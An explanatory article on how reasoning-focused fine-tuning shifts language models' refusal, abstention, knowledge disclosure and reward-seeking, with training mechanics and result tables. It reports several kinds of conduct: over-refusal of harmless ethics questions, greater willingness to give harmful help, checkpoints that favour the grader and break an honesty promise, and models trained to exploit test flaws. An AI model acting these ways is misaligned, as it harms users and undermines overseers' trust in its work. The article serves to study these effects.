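# Unintended changes to refusal and knowledge disclosure from reasoning-focused fine-tuning of language models

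## Reasoning training and the behaviours it leaves unscored

Reasoning-focused fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model to raise its scores on multi-step tasks such as mathematics and code. The resulting reasoning models write out their working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The training can also change how a model behaves on prompts unrelated to mathematics. Afterwards, the model may help with a request it used to refuse, guess where it used to admit ignorance, or recall a fact it used to get wrong. Which of these changes occur, and how strongly, depends a good deal on the training method and the original model.

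### Where refusal comes from

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of web pages, code, papers and books, and stores most of its factual knowledge in its parameters. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that because prediction was the only objective, a base model reproduces the patterns of its data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxic language. Given a request for bomb-making instructions, it might produce a refusal, a forum reply or more requests like it.

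Two further stages turn this model into an assistant. Instruction tuning, as defined in *Large Language Models* (2026), trains the model on instructions paired with example answers. Preference tuning then trains it on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no scoring model. It takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the language model's parameters to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) traces this two-stage recipe to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model.

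Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it would do harm or break a rule. A model normally learns it during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, from a modest share of the examples. That share can be estimated for the Olmo 3 models, because the Allen Institute for AI and its partners published all the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 90,000 safety prompts among the 2.27 million supervised examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and just under 12,000 among the 200,000 prompts for preference tuning. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers compared refusals written by people with ones their own model produced under a suitable system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), and used the model's refusals as the chosen answers in their DPO pairs.

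Reasoning training usually comes after all this. In Olmo 3, the last stage uses roughly 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Whatever the model learned about refusing therefore has to persist without fresh examples. The model could still refuse more or less often afterwards, and the 32-billion-parameter model's safety average rose slightly over the stage.

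Other developers order the stages differently. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline with reasoning training early and an explicit safety reward near the end. Its developers trained a safety scorer on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning. The pipeline in *GLM-5* (2026) starts with supervised training on chat, reasoning and coding, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks such as software engineering, then for general conversation. Its developers warn that optimising for one objective after another can erode abilities from earlier stages, and they add a final stage to recover them.

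Refusal can also erode before any reasoning training begins. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that models refused less after DPO on a general preference dataset than they had after supervised tuning. The decline was smaller in models trained on safety-related text at the end of pretraining.

### Two routes to a reasoning model

The first route is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces. Developers collect problems with written-out solutions, usually from another model, and train their own model to reproduce those solutions token by token. This is called distillation when the other model is a stronger teacher. Instruction tuning, which uses the same mathematics on ordinary answers, is often called SFT too. For Olmo 3, most of the traces came from two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

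DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the traces and the answers for the safety prompts in the Olmo 3 data, so the student was learning to refuse or comply as its teacher did, as well as to imitate its mathematics. Developers know that students can pick up unwanted habits this way. For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta discarded every teacher trace that revealed the teacher's identity, to keep the smaller model from adopting that identity. A slightly greater willingness to answer dubious questions is much harder to filter out than a name, which is easy to search for.

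The second route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by Lambert and colleagues. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, with no solution to copy. An automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, and the model gets a reward for the attempts that pass. For code, the check is a set of test cases. The main practical difference from SFT is that the training data are on-policy, meaning that the current version of the model generated them. SFT text comes from outside and may look quite unlike anything the model would have written.

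Some recent pipelines combine features of SFT and reinforcement learning. Muse Glimmer, for example, goes through on-policy distillation between the two stages. The student model generates an attempt, and a teacher model then provides feedback on each token based on what the teacher would likely have generated there. GLM-5's final recovery stage uses a similar method, with the model's own earlier checkpoints as the teachers.

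To show that reasoning-focused fine-tuning changed a behaviour, researchers need to compare the fine-tuned model with the model it started from. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 from the base model underneath DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, rather than from V3 itself. Researchers nevertheless often treat the difference between R1 and V3 as the effect of reinforcement learning. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), who use this pair among others in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, note that such comparisons between released models are observational and do not isolate reinforcement learning. The starting model matters particularly for refusal, because a model that goes straight from pretraining into reasoning training has had no refusal training to forget.

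### One update, with eight answers

The most common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 5, which is 1. The model makes eight attempts. It answers 1 in three of them, gives a wrong number in four, and in the last concludes that it can't determine the answer.

The checker looks only at the final answer. In its simplest form it gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, so the rewards are three ones and five zeros, and the group average is 3/8, or 0.375. Each attempt then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group (about 0.484 in this case):

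- each of the three correct attempts: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- each of the five others: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

The update changes the parameters so that tokens throughout the three correct attempts become more likely and tokens throughout the other five become less likely. If one of the three reached 1 through a mistake that happened to cancel out, the update reinforces the mistake too. It penalizes the attempt that ended in an admission of ignorance exactly as much as the ones that ended in a wrong number.

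Group sizes vary between real runs, with DeepSeek-R1 using groups of 16 and GLM-5 groups of 32. On reasoning problems, DeepSeek also rewards putting the working between the right tags. Ettinger and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives too much weight to problems the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They also discard groups in which all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, because every advantage is then zero and there is nothing to learn. Most versions also clip the update. In GLM-5, moving a token's probability in the favoured direction brings no further gain once it has risen by 28 per cent or fallen by 20 per cent.

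The training objective can also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) In principle, a strong enough penalty would restrain changes in unrelated behaviour, but in practice the penalty is often weak or absent. Guo and colleagues give it a weight of 0.001. Under their formula, doubling the probability of one of the correct attempts above adds a penalty of about 0.0002, against a gain of about 1.3. They also replace the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty slows drift without tying the model to where it started. Olmo 3 and GLM-5 were trained without the penalty, Olmo 3 to allow less restricted updates and GLM-5 to speed up improvement. Even where developers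 keep it, they compute it on the training problems, and an average over mathematics problems contains no direct information about how the model answers a request for malware.

### Five behaviours that a test can confuse

At least five kinds of behaviour may shift during such training, and they can move independently of one another.

*Refusing harmful requests*, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, is the behaviour that safety training aims to produce. *Over-refusal* is refusing a harmless request, such as one asking how to kill a frozen process on a computer. *Abstention*, which is unrelated to harm, means saying that the model doesn't know the answer, or that the question has none, instead of giving one. *Knowledge access* is how reliably the model can produce a fact stored in its parameters. *Giving out withheld knowledge* means stating facts that the model can produce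 but that its developers have trained or instructed it not to give, such as a password in its system prompt.

The first three all look like a model declining to answer, and a single refusal rate adds them together. Take an invented test with 100 prompts of each kind:

| Kind of prompt | Declines before training | Declines after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless request that sounds dangerous | 10 | 50 |
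| Question nobody could answer | 50 | 40 |
| All 300 prompts | 150 | 150 |

The overall refusal rate is 50 per cent both times. Yet the model has become worse on every row.

Published work uses "refusal" for different behaviours. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states that refusal rates often collapse after RLVR, meaning that models give confident answers where they previously said "I don't know". A reader could mistake this for a finding about dangerous requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses "refusal" both for declining harmless ethics questions and for declining questions about events after the model's training data ends, but it reports the two separately from each other and from its score on harmful prompts.

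A model may fail to state a fact for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues ask models what code 57.95 means in ICD-9-CM, a system of codes for diagnoses and medical procedures. The correct answer is replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter. A model that gets this wrong may never have learned it, or may have the fact in its parameters but fail to recall it when asked directly. One ordinary instruction-tuned model in their study failed to recall the code directly but succeeded when prompted to work down the hierarchy from the chapter to the block of codes to the procedure. A model may also be able to answer but decline because a hospital has instructed it not to discuss procedure codes. Someone who sees only that the correct description is missing cannot tell which explanation applies. If the description appears after reasoning training, the model may have learned the fact, become better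 at recalling it, or stopped following the instruction. Only the last would be a failure of restraint.

### What "unintended" means

A change is unintended here when the reward has no term that encourages or measures it. The checker in the example above read one number at the end of each attempt, so if the same training run made the model more willing to write malware, the reward would have neither favoured nor registered that change. SFT has no reward, but its effects on refusal can be unintended in a similar way, because developers pick the traces for their correct answers and don't check whether training on them changes refusal. By contrast, the improvement in DeepSeek-R1's language consistency was intended, because Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language after the model had mixed English and Chinese in its traces.

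Unintended changes can be beneficial, such as better recall of medical codes. Tu and colleagues focus on the drawbacks, which they call the "RLVR tax". These include fewer abstentions, worse calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) and weaker instruction following. They argue that the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR, since similar patterns appear after SFT on reasoning data.

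Kini and colleagues argue that developers who report mainly reasoning scores can easily miss such damage, because it tends to appear on kinds of prompts that mathematics and coding benchmarks don't contain. In their survey of technical reports, those for the open reasoning models Qwen3, DeepScaleR and s1 included no safety evaluation.

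## How a reward for correct answers can move other behaviour

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, RLVR run all the way to its optimum would not change a model's safety at all. The algebra is correct, but its premises fit real training runs imperfectly, particularly for the harmful requests that matter most.

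### Reweighting the paths to an answer

Cho and colleagues treat a response as two random draws. The model first draws a path, meaning a general pattern of reasoning, from a finite list, and then draws the tokens along that path. For a given prompt, each path r has a fixed chance g(r) of succeeding and a fixed chance s(r) of producing a safe response. Training changes how often the model takes each path, but Cho and colleagues assume it does not change how the model draws tokens along a given path.

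The training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, so β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The model that maximises this objective takes path r with probability

p\*(r) = p_ref(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where p_ref(r) is the starting model's probability of taking that path, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Paths that succeed often gain probability at the expense of paths that succeed rarely, and the shift is larger when β is small. Safety appears nowhere in the formula. It changes only if the paths that gain probability are safer, or less safe, than the ones that lose it.

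The size of that change also has a formula. If w(r) stands for exp(g(r)/β), then

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with the covariance and the mean both computed over the starting model's paths. Cho and colleagues present this as an upper bound on how far safety can drift, but their own proof makes it an equality, so it gives the exact change and its direction. When success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays where it was.

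The paper also gives a worst-case bound for prompts where independence fails. The change in safety cannot exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the new and old path probabilities. This divergence is the average squared relative change in each path's probability, weighted by the old probabilities.

Here is an invented model with two paths and β = 0.5:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
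| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chance of success | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a safe response | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight, exp(g/β) | 1.49 | 4.95 |
| Starting probability × weight | 0.90 | 1.98 |
| Probability after training | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The model's success rate rises from 0.44 to 0.61, while its safety falls from 0.80 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) to about 0.66 (0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.5). The covariance formula gives the same drop, −0.415 / 2.876 = −0.144. Path A is now 0.52 times as likely as before and path B is 1.72 times as likely, so the divergence is 0.6 × 0.48² + 0.4 × 0.72², or about 0.35. The worst-case bound is the square root of this divergence, and it allows a change of 0.59, about four times the actual drop.

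If both paths had been safe with probability 0.8, the model would still shift towards path B by the same amount and gain the same accuracy, because the weights don't depend on safety. Its safety would stay at 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.8 = 0.8.

### Prompts that earn no reward

The reward and the KL penalty apply only to the training prompts, which are mostly mathematics and code. Nearly every path on these prompts is safe, so safety hardly varies and the covariance is close to zero. The theorem holds here, but it has little bearing on refusal.

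For a malware request, the paths differ greatly in safety, but there is no correct answer to reward. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward is zero outside its target tasks, which would make success and safety independent. This would work if the training prompts included harmful requests, with zero reward and the KL penalty applied. Every weight would then be exp(0) = 1, so the optimal model would treat those requests just as the starting model did.

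Normally, though, the training set contains no such requests. The theorem treats each prompt separately and therefore leaves behaviour on absent prompts undetermined.

In a real network, the same parameters process an algebra problem and a request for malware. An update that makes long, persistent problem-solving more likely on the algebra problem will probably have some effect on the response to the malware request, and the theorem does not limit that effect. Cho and colleagues measured little change in harmfulness after RLVR, which is evidence that the effect was small in the models they tested but does not confirm the theorem.

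Such spillover is hard to predict. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, describes how a research group used supervised fine-tuning to train models towards or away from each of 24 behavioural tendencies and measured what happened to the others. Before releasing the results, the group invited outsiders to predict them. The best outside entry scored 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no information and 0.85 was the highest possible score. It scored 0.28 if the predictions it left blank are counted as predictions of no change. The group trained the tendencies directly, so these results may not carry over to mathematics training.

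The size of β is another difficulty, because a value as large as 0.5 would be very unusual. Cho and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter models with a β of 0.0001 and their 32-billion-parameter model with 0.001, the value also used for DeepSeek-R1. At 0.001, path B's weight in the example would exceed path A's by a factor of e^600, so the optimal model would take path B essentially every time and its safety would fall to 0.5. Tu and colleagues describe a penalty towards the starting model as typical of RLVR, but Olmo 3 and GLM-5 have none, which makes β zero and the formula undefined.

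Actual training runs stop long before such an extreme optimum, and Cho and colleagues stopped theirs early. The formula therefore describes the optimum that training moves toward, and a run with a weak penalty may move only a small part of the way there.

The worst-case bound also becomes less informative as β shrinks. A safety score lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 rules out no possible change. With β = 0.1, the bound in the example is 1.22, while the true change is 0.30. If training concentrated all the model's probability on a path that the starting model took once in a hundred attempts, the bound would be almost 10. The bound is informative only when training has barely changed the model, which is also when there is less to worry about.

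### Following a trait from one update to the next

A more general result does without the optimum. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a rule for the effect of each update on a trait, which is any property of a response that someone can score. Examples are whether the response flatters the user or whether it is a refusal. The level of a trait is its average score over the model's responses. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the response,

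change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the response's score and ω is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's responses are curt, and that an update makes curt responses 10 per cent more likely. The covariance is 0.02, and the share of curt responses rises to 22 per cent.

This is part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. The full equation has a second term for cases where the score of a given response can change. The score can change when the trait is measured inside the network, because an update may alter how the model represents a concept. Refusal doesn't need the second term, because the same response counts as a refusal whichever version of the model wrote it.

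The drift formula of Cho and colleagues is the same identity applied to a single step from the starting model to the optimum. The rule of Soubki and colleagues requires neither a KL penalty nor an optimum, and it applies to any set of prompts, including ones that never appear in training. But ω can be computed only after the update, and they state clearly that the equation accounts for changes and does not forecast them.

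Soubki and colleagues first tested whether a reward can change a trait it doesn't measure in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward. A response could also have a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They call this hitchhiking. If no response had the trait at the start, it could not spread, however strong its correlation with quality.

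Next, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a GRPO-style method. Prompts included an answer suggested by another person, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. When the training suggestions had been right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or training had included no suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the final model's answers. The covariances, summed over the run, matched the measured change from the starting model to within 0.033.

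"Hitchhiking" is a slightly inaccurate word for this result, because the trait itself helped earn the reward. When suggestions are usually right, following them usually gives correct answers. The experiment is relevant to refusal because the model's habit of following suggestions persisted on questions where it led to wrong answers. A habit of working towards a complete answer, which is useful on every training problem, might likewise persist on requests that the model should decline.

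Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of another small model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, through 20 GRPO updates on school-level word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally weakened. Most of the change came within the first five updates, but accuracy kept improving after that. If refusal behaves similarly, it may already have shifted by the time a developer sees much progress on benchmarks.

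### Imitated text and the model's own text

SFT on another model's traces can move a model further from where it started than RLVR does. In the reweighting formula for RLVR, a path's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor. So a path that the starting model never takes stays at zero, and a rare path becomes common only if it succeeds much more often than other paths or the penalty is very weak. The SFT objective, as Cho and colleagues write it, is to make the reference tokens as probable as possible, with no term that ties the model to its starting point. With enough data and a large enough network, the optimum is the distribution of the imitated text, whatever the starting model was.

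A single update shows the same difference. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Suppose the model would begin a solution with a certain token only once in 1,000 attempts. If a teacher's trace begins with that token, SFT raises the token's logit in proportion to 1 − 0.001, or 0.999. This factor is closer to 1 for rarer tokens, so SFT raises the logit most when the model was least likely to choose the teacher's token.

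Under RLVR, the model first has to produce the opening itself, and only one attempt in 1,000 contains it. In the GRPO update that Soubki and colleagues write out for their toy model, the push from an attempt is its advantage multiplied by the same 0.999. Even if the attempt with the opening is the only correct one in a group of eight, which gives it an advantage of about 2.65, the average push per attempt is roughly 0.0026, nearly 400 times weaker than the push from one SFT example.

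SFT can also change a model's behaviour on problems it already solves. Under RLVR, a problem that the model solves on every attempt has no further effect. Under SFT, a teacher's solution to the same problem would still train the student to imitate the teacher's phrasing, length and manner, even though the student needs none of these to get the answer right. These incidental habits may include the teacher's readiness to start work on whatever it receives.

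Some evidence suggests that RLVR mostly makes a model favour certain answers it could already give. Tu and colleagues review studies in which the gap between a starting model and its RLVR-trained version shrank once both had the same number of attempts at each problem. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that RLVR eliminates more kinds of answer than it adds. But in one long training run with KL control and periodic resets, the trained model reportedly found solutions that sampling from the starting model did not.

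*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post from a research training programme, makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in a qualitatively different way from pretraining or SFT. The author asks readers to treat this as "watercooler talk", and the argument about probabilities doesn't depend on it.

That argument describes a tendency, and there can be exceptions. Thousands of small on-policy updates add up, especially without a KL penalty. SFT on text that the model could easily have generated itself would change it very little, so the source of the text matters at least as much as the training method. On-policy distillation falls between SFT and on-policy RL, because the student generates the text but the teacher's probabilities set the target.

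How far fine-tuning moves a model is also a poor measure of harm. A student that moves a long way towards a teacher with good refusals may refuse better, and a small shift could damage refusal that was only weakly established. The argument is a reason to expect larger side effects from SFT on a teacher's traces, but it doesn't show whether they will be good or bad.

### When the favoured trait is attention to the grader

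*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, a more troubling unrewarded trait than the fairly simple habits described so far. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Ordinary training can't penalise this trait directly, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one produce the same outputs and earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

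The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that presented a false claim as fact. They did not use the simpler method of stating the claim in the prompt, because capable models often recognise such a statement as a test and answer accordingly. The documents described only what various authorities preferred, not how AI models behaved, so that a model could not score as a reward-seeker merely by imitating them.

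In early trials, the documents covered one authority at a time. The models tended to infer that everyone else shared that authority's preference, which made the results impossible to interpret. The final method therefore gives two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of the model is taught that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer the alternative, and a second copy is taught the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, each will use the style it was taught the grader prefers more often than the other copy does. The researchers first tried this on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three.

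They then applied it to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were just better at learning from the documents.

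The preferences in those tests were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Another test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task:

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, if the grader is said to reward task completion | Promise broken, if the grader is said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

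The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The early figures need some care, because both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its previous level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient in general. The comparison is between two points in the same run, so it doesn't measure the change from the model that entered reinforcement learning. The upward trend appeared on only some of the coding and alignment tasks.

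The covariance rule suggests how a reward for passing tests could have this effect. On many coding problems, an attempt is more likely to pass if it includes some thought about what the tests check. GRPO then reinforces the thoughts about the grader along with the rest of the attempt, although the reward is only for passing.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not replicate the o3 result. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in data, scale and much else, so the failure doesn't show what caused the difference. Still, it means that the o3 result is a finding about one run and that RLVR doesn't reliably produce reward-seekers.

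Training that rewards cheating seems to make a model shift much further in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues compared the original gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They report that it held up in tests across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. A developer who knew which pressure was responsible for a change in behaviour could adjust that part of the training instead of trying to suppress the behaviour afterwards.

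The variety of the training tasks may be one such pressure. Training reinforces a trick that works in one of 100 environments only about one per cent of the time, while it reinforces a habit that helps in all of them throughout. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training made reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start, although rarer reward-seeking needed more variety. The paper presents the link between variety and reward-seeking only as a hypothesis.

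Neither Højmark and colleagues nor *Physics of RL* tested whether models refuse harmful requests. If the reasoning carries over to refusal, then refusal is vulnerable during RLVR, because attempting a full answer can earn a reward on every mathematics and coding problem in the training set, while declining never does. Adding more kinds of problem wouldn't help unless some rewarded declining.

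## Refusing harmful requests before and after training

If SFT on a teacher's traces changes a model more than RLVR does, it should also weaken refusal more. Cho and colleagues can compare the two methods directly because three of the reasoning models they tested started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that refuses most harmful requests. Other groups made two of them, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, by SFT on mathematics traces. Cho and colleagues made the third by RLVR on mathematics problems.

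### One chat model, two routes

Each model received 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. The largest, I-BeaverTails, supplies 1,000 prompts covering many kinds of harm. The others cover hate speech (178 prompts), physical danger (100), general harmful questions (100) and polarising topics such as immigration (40). The models had no system prompt, and every answer began with the prefilled words "Let's think step by step".

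Their main judge was the HarmBench classifier, a language model that decides whether a response is a clear instance of the requested harm. Its rules exclude vague or very short responses. The unsafe rate, which Cho and colleagues call the harmfulness rate, is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge finds to give substantive harmful help. A model can attempt a harmful request and produce nothing usable, so a response that isn't unsafe isn't necessarily a refusal.

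The table shows their average rates across the five collections, weighted by the number of prompts, and accuracy on two mathematics tests. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and AIME is a much harder school competition.

| Model | Unsafe rate | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | 9.8% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| After RLVR | 13.8% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| After SFT: OpenThinker-32B | 25.0% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
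| After SFT: s1.1-32B | 44.1% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

All three reasoning models gave harmful help more often than the starting model, the two SFT models by a wide margin. Their average increase was 24.75 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 22.7 to 26.7). A second judge, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 4, scored the SFT models 0.83 points higher than their starting model.

The mathematics columns show that RLVR had barely improved this model, while SFT had raised its AIME score at least fourfold. The table therefore compares a light intervention with two heavy ones, and it doesn't show how an RLVR run strong enough to reach 60 per cent on AIME would have affected refusal. RLVR on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised MATH500 accuracy from 64.6 to 78.2 per cent and the unsafe rate only from 26.0 to 28.6 per cent. This may mean that stronger RLVR does little damage to refusal,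 but the evidence is limited because a base model has little refusal to lose.

### An average that hides a rise

Across six RLVR models, Cho and colleagues report an average change in the unsafe rate of −0.032, a fall of about three percentage points. Their title says that RLVR maintains safety guardrails, and this average is the main evidence for it. The same weighting by number of prompts reproduces the average and breaks it down by model:

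| Starting model | RLVR training | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.8% | 13.8% |

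(REINFORCE++ is an alternative to GRPO.) The whole fall in harmful help comes from the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model that gave harmful help on 60 per cent of the prompts before any RLVR. The other four all became less safe, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. These include all three that started as chat models, the only ones that had refusal training before RLVR.

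After REINFORCE++, the classifier flagged 38 per cent of the mathematics model's I-BeaverTails responses, down from 63 per cent, but the second judge's average score fell only slightly, from 2.90 to 2.76 out of 4. The model may still have gone along with most requests but less often given what the classifier counted as clear harmful help, in which case the improvement did not come from more refusals.

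Cho and colleagues tested whether the models had become more harmful, against a null hypothesis of no change, and got p-values of 0.971 for the score and 1.000 for the unsafe rate. One-sided p-values this close to 1 mean that the pooled data show no sign of an increase, but they don't establish that the models are equally safe before and after training. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set in advance the largest change they considered negligible, and then find that the whole confidence interval lay within that margin. Their interval for the unsafe rate runs from −4.1 to −2.3 points and excludes zero, which, taken at face value, indicates an average decrease.

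An average can also hide an increase in one model's unsafe answers. On I-BeaverTails, the largest collection, the 32-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate rose from 0.099 to 0.157 under RLVR. The standard errors are 0.009 and 0.012, so the increase is well beyond sampling error. Its rates on the four smaller collections moved by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Cho and colleagues describe the effect of model size as slight, which is fair for the harmfulness scores averaged over collections, but a developer would probably want to know that this model gave over 50% more harmful answers on I-BeaverTails.

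### Three routes compared with chat models

Kini and colleagues covered more behaviours and smaller models. They compared ten reasoning models with five chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy, and questions about events before and after the end of the training data. They grouped the reasoning models by training method. The SFT group has s1.1 models in three sizes, the distillation group has four models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and the main reinforcement learning group has DeepScaleR-1.5B and two versions of Qwen3-4B. The stereotyping test used a slightly different set of models.

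These are their averages for each route, leaving aside safety and privacy:

| Measure | Chat models | SFT | Distillation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless ethics question | 0.5% | 82.7% | 32.0% | 15.8% |
| Declines a question about 2023 | 12.4% | 73.6% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Declines a question about late 2025 | 24.5% | 77.4% | 8.2% | 16.7% |
| Toxicity when continuing a toxic sentence | 17.7 | 41.9 | 20.3 | 31.4 |
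| Same, when told not to be toxic | 13.5 | 40.9 | 13.8 | 20.9 |
| Expresses a stereotype, neutral prompt | 4.9% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 14.4% |

The table has no row for harmful requests because Kini and colleagues ran that test only on the distilled models. They used requests for help with violence, fraud, self-harm and animal abuse from the HADES dataset. The chat models resisted about 80 per cent of the prompts and the distilled models about 20 per cent. The nearest evidence for the SFT and GRPO models is a toxicity test, in which the models continued an offensive sentence and Google's Perspective API scored the text they wrote. The SFT models again did worst, and explicitly instructing them to avoid toxic content made almost no difference to their toxicity.

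Averaging over different sets of models also distorts some of the gaps. Except in the stereotyping row, the chat-model column averages all five chat models, although each training route used only some of them as baselines. The three SFT baselines had an average toxicity of 24.0, compared with 17.7 for all five chat models, so the real increase under SFT is smaller than it looks. The GRPO baselines averaged only 9.7, so the increase under GRPO is larger than it looks.

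The paper's headline figure shows mathematics accuracy rising and results on all six dimensions getting worse, but these changes come from models trained by different routes. The safety decline comes from the distilled models, the worse stereotyping result from GRPO, and the worse results on toxicity, ethical judgement, privacy and the news questions from SFT. The accuracy gain is an average over three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one from each route. The SFT model scored below its baseline on MATH500, at 42.4 per cent against 49.8, so the route behind four of the six declines contributed nothing to the gain. A reader could easily misread the figure as showing one model that became much better at mathematics and much worse at everything else.

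### Refusing to say whether something is wrong

Kini and colleagues asked the models to judge short, harmless scenarios as "wrong" or "not wrong", such as telling a frightened little brother that the dentist is going to hurt. The chat models declined 0.52 per cent of these questions, and the SFT models declined 82.73 per cent. By size, the SFT models declined 100 per cent (1.5 billion parameters), 72.3 per cent (7 billion) and 75.9 per cent (14 billion).

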